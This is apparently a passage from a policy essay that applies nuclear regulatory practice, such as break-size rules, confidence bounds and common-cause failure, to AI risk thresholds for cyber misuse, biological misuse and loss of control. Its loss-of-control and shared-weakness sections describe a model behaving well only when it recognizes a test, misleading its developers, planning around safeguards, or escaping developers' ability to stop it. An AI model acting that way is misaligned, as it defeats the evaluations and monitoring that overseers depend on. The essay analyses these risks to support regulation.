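With a limit of $1 billion, using the median would set the capability threshold somewhere between 20 and 60 percent. Using the 95th percentile, as the NRC staff did, would set it below 5 percent, so almost any success would cross it. This calculation works as well for AI as for pipes, but Anterola and colleagues have not yet done it for cyberattacks because their model uses single values instead of ranges.

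They propose to trigger stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing the attack is distinguishable from zero. Their reasons are that no model before 2026 had completed the attack and that any success is easy to recognize, so the proposal doesn't depend on the damage estimates. To avoid reacting to one lucky attempt, they require the lower confidence bound on the rate to be above zero. But with the standard method they name, one success in any number of attempts puts the bound above zero, so a single lucky attempt would still trigger the safeguards.

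The opposite mistake, concluding that a model lacks an ability it has, is more dangerous. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time, as GPT-5.5 did, has an 11 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. After ten failures, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is still 26 percent, and lowering that bound to 5 percent would take 59 failures in a row. An AI rule that used the upper bound, as DG-1454 does for reactors, would require safeguards until the bound was low enough, which would give developers a reason to run more tests.

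The staff then moved their line to allow for what the panel had left out. An AI regulator could list omissions too, such as larger computing budgets, better tools that users build after release, and stolen weights. Testers can check some of these, for instance by repeating the test with ten times the budget. The regulator would find it harder to choose a natural place for the new line. Pressurized-water reactors had a wide gap in size between the attached pipes and the 30-inch main ones, but AI capability rises fairly steadily. The average on the simulated attack rose from 11 steps in November 2025 to 16 in February 2026 and 22 in April, so a margin of five steps would have lasted about three months.

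Finally, the NRC gave owners more freedom above the transition break size but still required them to cope with these larger breaks. AI developers get more freedom *below* a capability threshold, so the equivalent requirement is a minimum set of safeguards for models estimated to be safe, such as monitoring, incident reporting and a tested way to withdraw the model. Frameworks that impose duties only above the threshold do not include this minimum.

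Models above the threshold need enough protection to bring the risk back under the limit. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview with open public access, Anterola and colleagues calculate $68 billion in added damage per year. Getting below $1 billion would require cutting dangerous users' access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have with open public access. Showing that safeguards achieve this would require data on how often people fool identity checks, evade monitoring or steal accounts, and some of these figures may not be public. The method's last step is possible in principle for a model that the developer hosts, but it fails for published weights because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

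### Biological weapons and loss of control

The conditions hold to very different degrees for the three main risks:

| Condition | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known ways to cause harm | Many | Main stages known | Disputed |
| Warnings | Frequent smaller attacks | Few | Tests, which a model may recognize |
| Record | Large, but losses are poorly measured | Almost none | None for catastrophes |
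| Pace of change | Fast | Slower for laboratory work | Fast |
| Ability to cope | Patches, backups, withdrawn access | Medical response | Unclear if the system resists |

Experts can at least divide the problem of biological weapons into stages, from choosing an agent to releasing it. Anterola and colleagues distinguish stages where the main obstacle is information from stages that require materials or hands-on skill. AI already helps a great deal with the information, but an attack fails if any necessary stage fails, so the practical obstacles still provide protection that does not depend on how a model behaves.

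Anterola and colleagues warn against treating that protection as permanent, because AI design tools and automated laboratories are weakening it. They also note that analysts can check estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage against real data for cyberattacks, but can't check any of the three for sophisticated biological attacks.

They could therefore only describe a possible threshold, which would be crossed if, at the 90th percentile of simulated outcomes, AI more than doubled an attacker's chance of success and the gain came from the practical stages. Nobody has yet produced estimates for those stages in a form that companies could share. Anthropic's trials show how hard it is to measure even part of this. Help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on laboratory protocols by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below the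 twofold increase that the company treats as a signal. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the differences could be due to chance.

These precedents are hardest to apply to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. The nearest nuclear precedent may be security, which British regulators exclude from their numerical limits. If a model could plan around its safeguards as an intelligent attacker does, risk estimates based on how it behaved in tests could be far too low.

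Anterola and colleagues did not try to estimate the harm from AI systems that automate AI research, which could make loss of control more likely, because they considered an estimate infeasible without a precedent. They instead set the threshold at a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the usual trend for at least three months. METR's November estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier rate, would be well below that.

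A limit on the speed of AI progress can show when other risk estimates are going out of date, though it does not measure how dangerous a model is. Reactor owners must recheck the transition break size before raising a plant's power, and AI developers could likewise have to redo their risk estimates whenever progress speeds up. A factor of five would be far too high a trigger, because even at the usual pace the simulated attack went from impossible to feasible within a few months.

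### Safeguards with a common weakness

AI developers use layers of protection too. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release, monitor how people use them, and restrict who has access. As in reactors, these layers may fail together. In 2025, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined this problem for alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI systems behave as intended. Combining these techniques adds little safety if they fail under the same conditions.

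Some AI safeguards could share weaknesses. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass its safety evaluation and also mislead the developers who use its behavior to guide further training. If a company monitors a model with a copy of itself, both may miss the same problem, much as independently written programs failed on the same inputs. Protections outside the model are less exposed to these shared weaknesses. For example, a check on orders for synthetic DNA works the same way whether or not the model that advised the buyer was honest.

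In an October 2026 review, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because their capabilities were limited. That is a reasonable way to judge current models, but a poor precedent for the next ones. Limited capability also makes other safeguards work better, because a weak model is easier to test and monitor. An increase in capability can therefore weaken several protections at once, making it what a reactor engineer would call a common cause of failure.

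A regulator could ask the developer what the risk would be if the model were as capable as the one expected in a year. If the current model's risk was low almost entirely because its capabilities were limited, the developer would have to show that its other safeguards worked before training or releasing the next model.

### The dispute over using numbers now

Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to adopt engineering methods. They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff, however unlikely that is. In one arrangement they suggest for AI, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models,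 and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

Koessler and colleagues, who also want companies to start using risk thresholds, argue that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, even if it never states the level. They also found a precedent in American nuclear regulation for using risk thresholds indirectly, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

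Critics of the analogy worry about false precision. Some of the specialists at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data, since detail can make a guess look accurate. In the cyber model, for example, Anterola and colleagues put the added damage at $67.90 billion. But they scaled it to their very uncertain figure for worldwide cybercrime damage, and the range for that figure alone would put the result between $14 billion and $136 billion. Once a number is in a regulation, people can easily forget the warnings that came with it.

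A more serious objection is that AI regulators can copy the engineering approach's risk estimates but not its safety guarantees. Nuclear regulators can tolerate low estimates for pipe breaks partly because plants must survive a break anyway. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands current AI models well enough to give comparable guarantees, and they call for research on provably safe systems. Their evidence that every industry has such guarantees is convincing for reactors and aircraft but weaker for cybersecurity, where their main example is a system that scores the severity of software flaws without guaranteeing safety.

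Some fixed requirements do not depend on understanding the model. A regulator could require that no single employee be able to release a model's weights, or that a company be able to shut down all copies of a hosted model within an hour, and inspectors could test both. Such rules would not prevent every disaster, but they would still offer protection if the risk estimates were wrong.

Nuclear history supports building risk models early but waiting to base requirements on their estimates. The 1975 study of reactor risk missed important ways an accident could happen, yet it gave engineers something to correct, and 15 years later the NRC still would not use such estimates as licensing requirements. Jackson and colleagues likewise think that building a model is useful before anyone trusts its totals, because it exposes hidden assumptions and missing evidence. AI regulators, however, may not have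 15 years to wait before relying on such estimates.

### Tightening and relaxing

Whether an estimate that tightens a rule needs as much support as one that relaxes it depends mainly on the cost of being wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent $1 billion in damage a year if a suspected danger is real. The safeguard is worth having if the danger has more than a 5 percent chance of being real, because 5 percent of $1 billion is $50 million. Someone who wants to add the safeguard therefore only has to show that the danger is reasonably plausible, while someone who wants to remove it under the same test has to show with at least 95 percent confidence that there is no danger.

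If the safeguard cost $800 million instead, the chance would have to be above 80 percent, and the case for tightening would need the stronger evidence. "Better safe than sorry" is therefore not a general rule. Restrictions can also cause harm. Anterola and colleagues leave out the benefits of AI to people who defend computer systems, and a restriction that kept them from using the best models could increase the damage from attacks.

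Their results still show how one model can support a strict rule better than a lenient one. They conclude that public access to the most capable models exceeds the $1 billion reference across the whole range for cybercrime damage. This would be true even if defenders used AI to cancel out all the added damage from less skilled attackers, which would leave about $18 billion. Their conclusion about access for vetted customers is much less secure, because such access stays under the reference at the central figure for cybercrime damage but can exceed it near the top of the range.

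The first conclusion is less certain than this suggests, because the range covers only one of the inputs. The estimates of how much AI helps attackers are also guesses, and if they were 100 times too high, public access would be under the reference as well. A regulator also cannot assume that a total is a lower bound just because the model leaves out some ways to cause harm, since exaggerated figures for the ones it includes could still make the total too high.

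Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. If a restriction turns out to be unnecessary, a developer can release the model next year, but no one can take back published weights. But rules are hard to remove in practice. The NRC, for example, has kept its large-pipe-break rule since 1974. A regulator that tightens a rule on weak evidence could therefore make the rule expire on a set date unless better evidence supports it.

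American nuclear policy makes some safety requirements hard to tighten. The executive order behind the 2026 proposals also tells the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun, because rebuilding a half-finished plant is very expensive. For AI, tightening costs least before a company trains or releases a model, when the evidence about that model is weakest.
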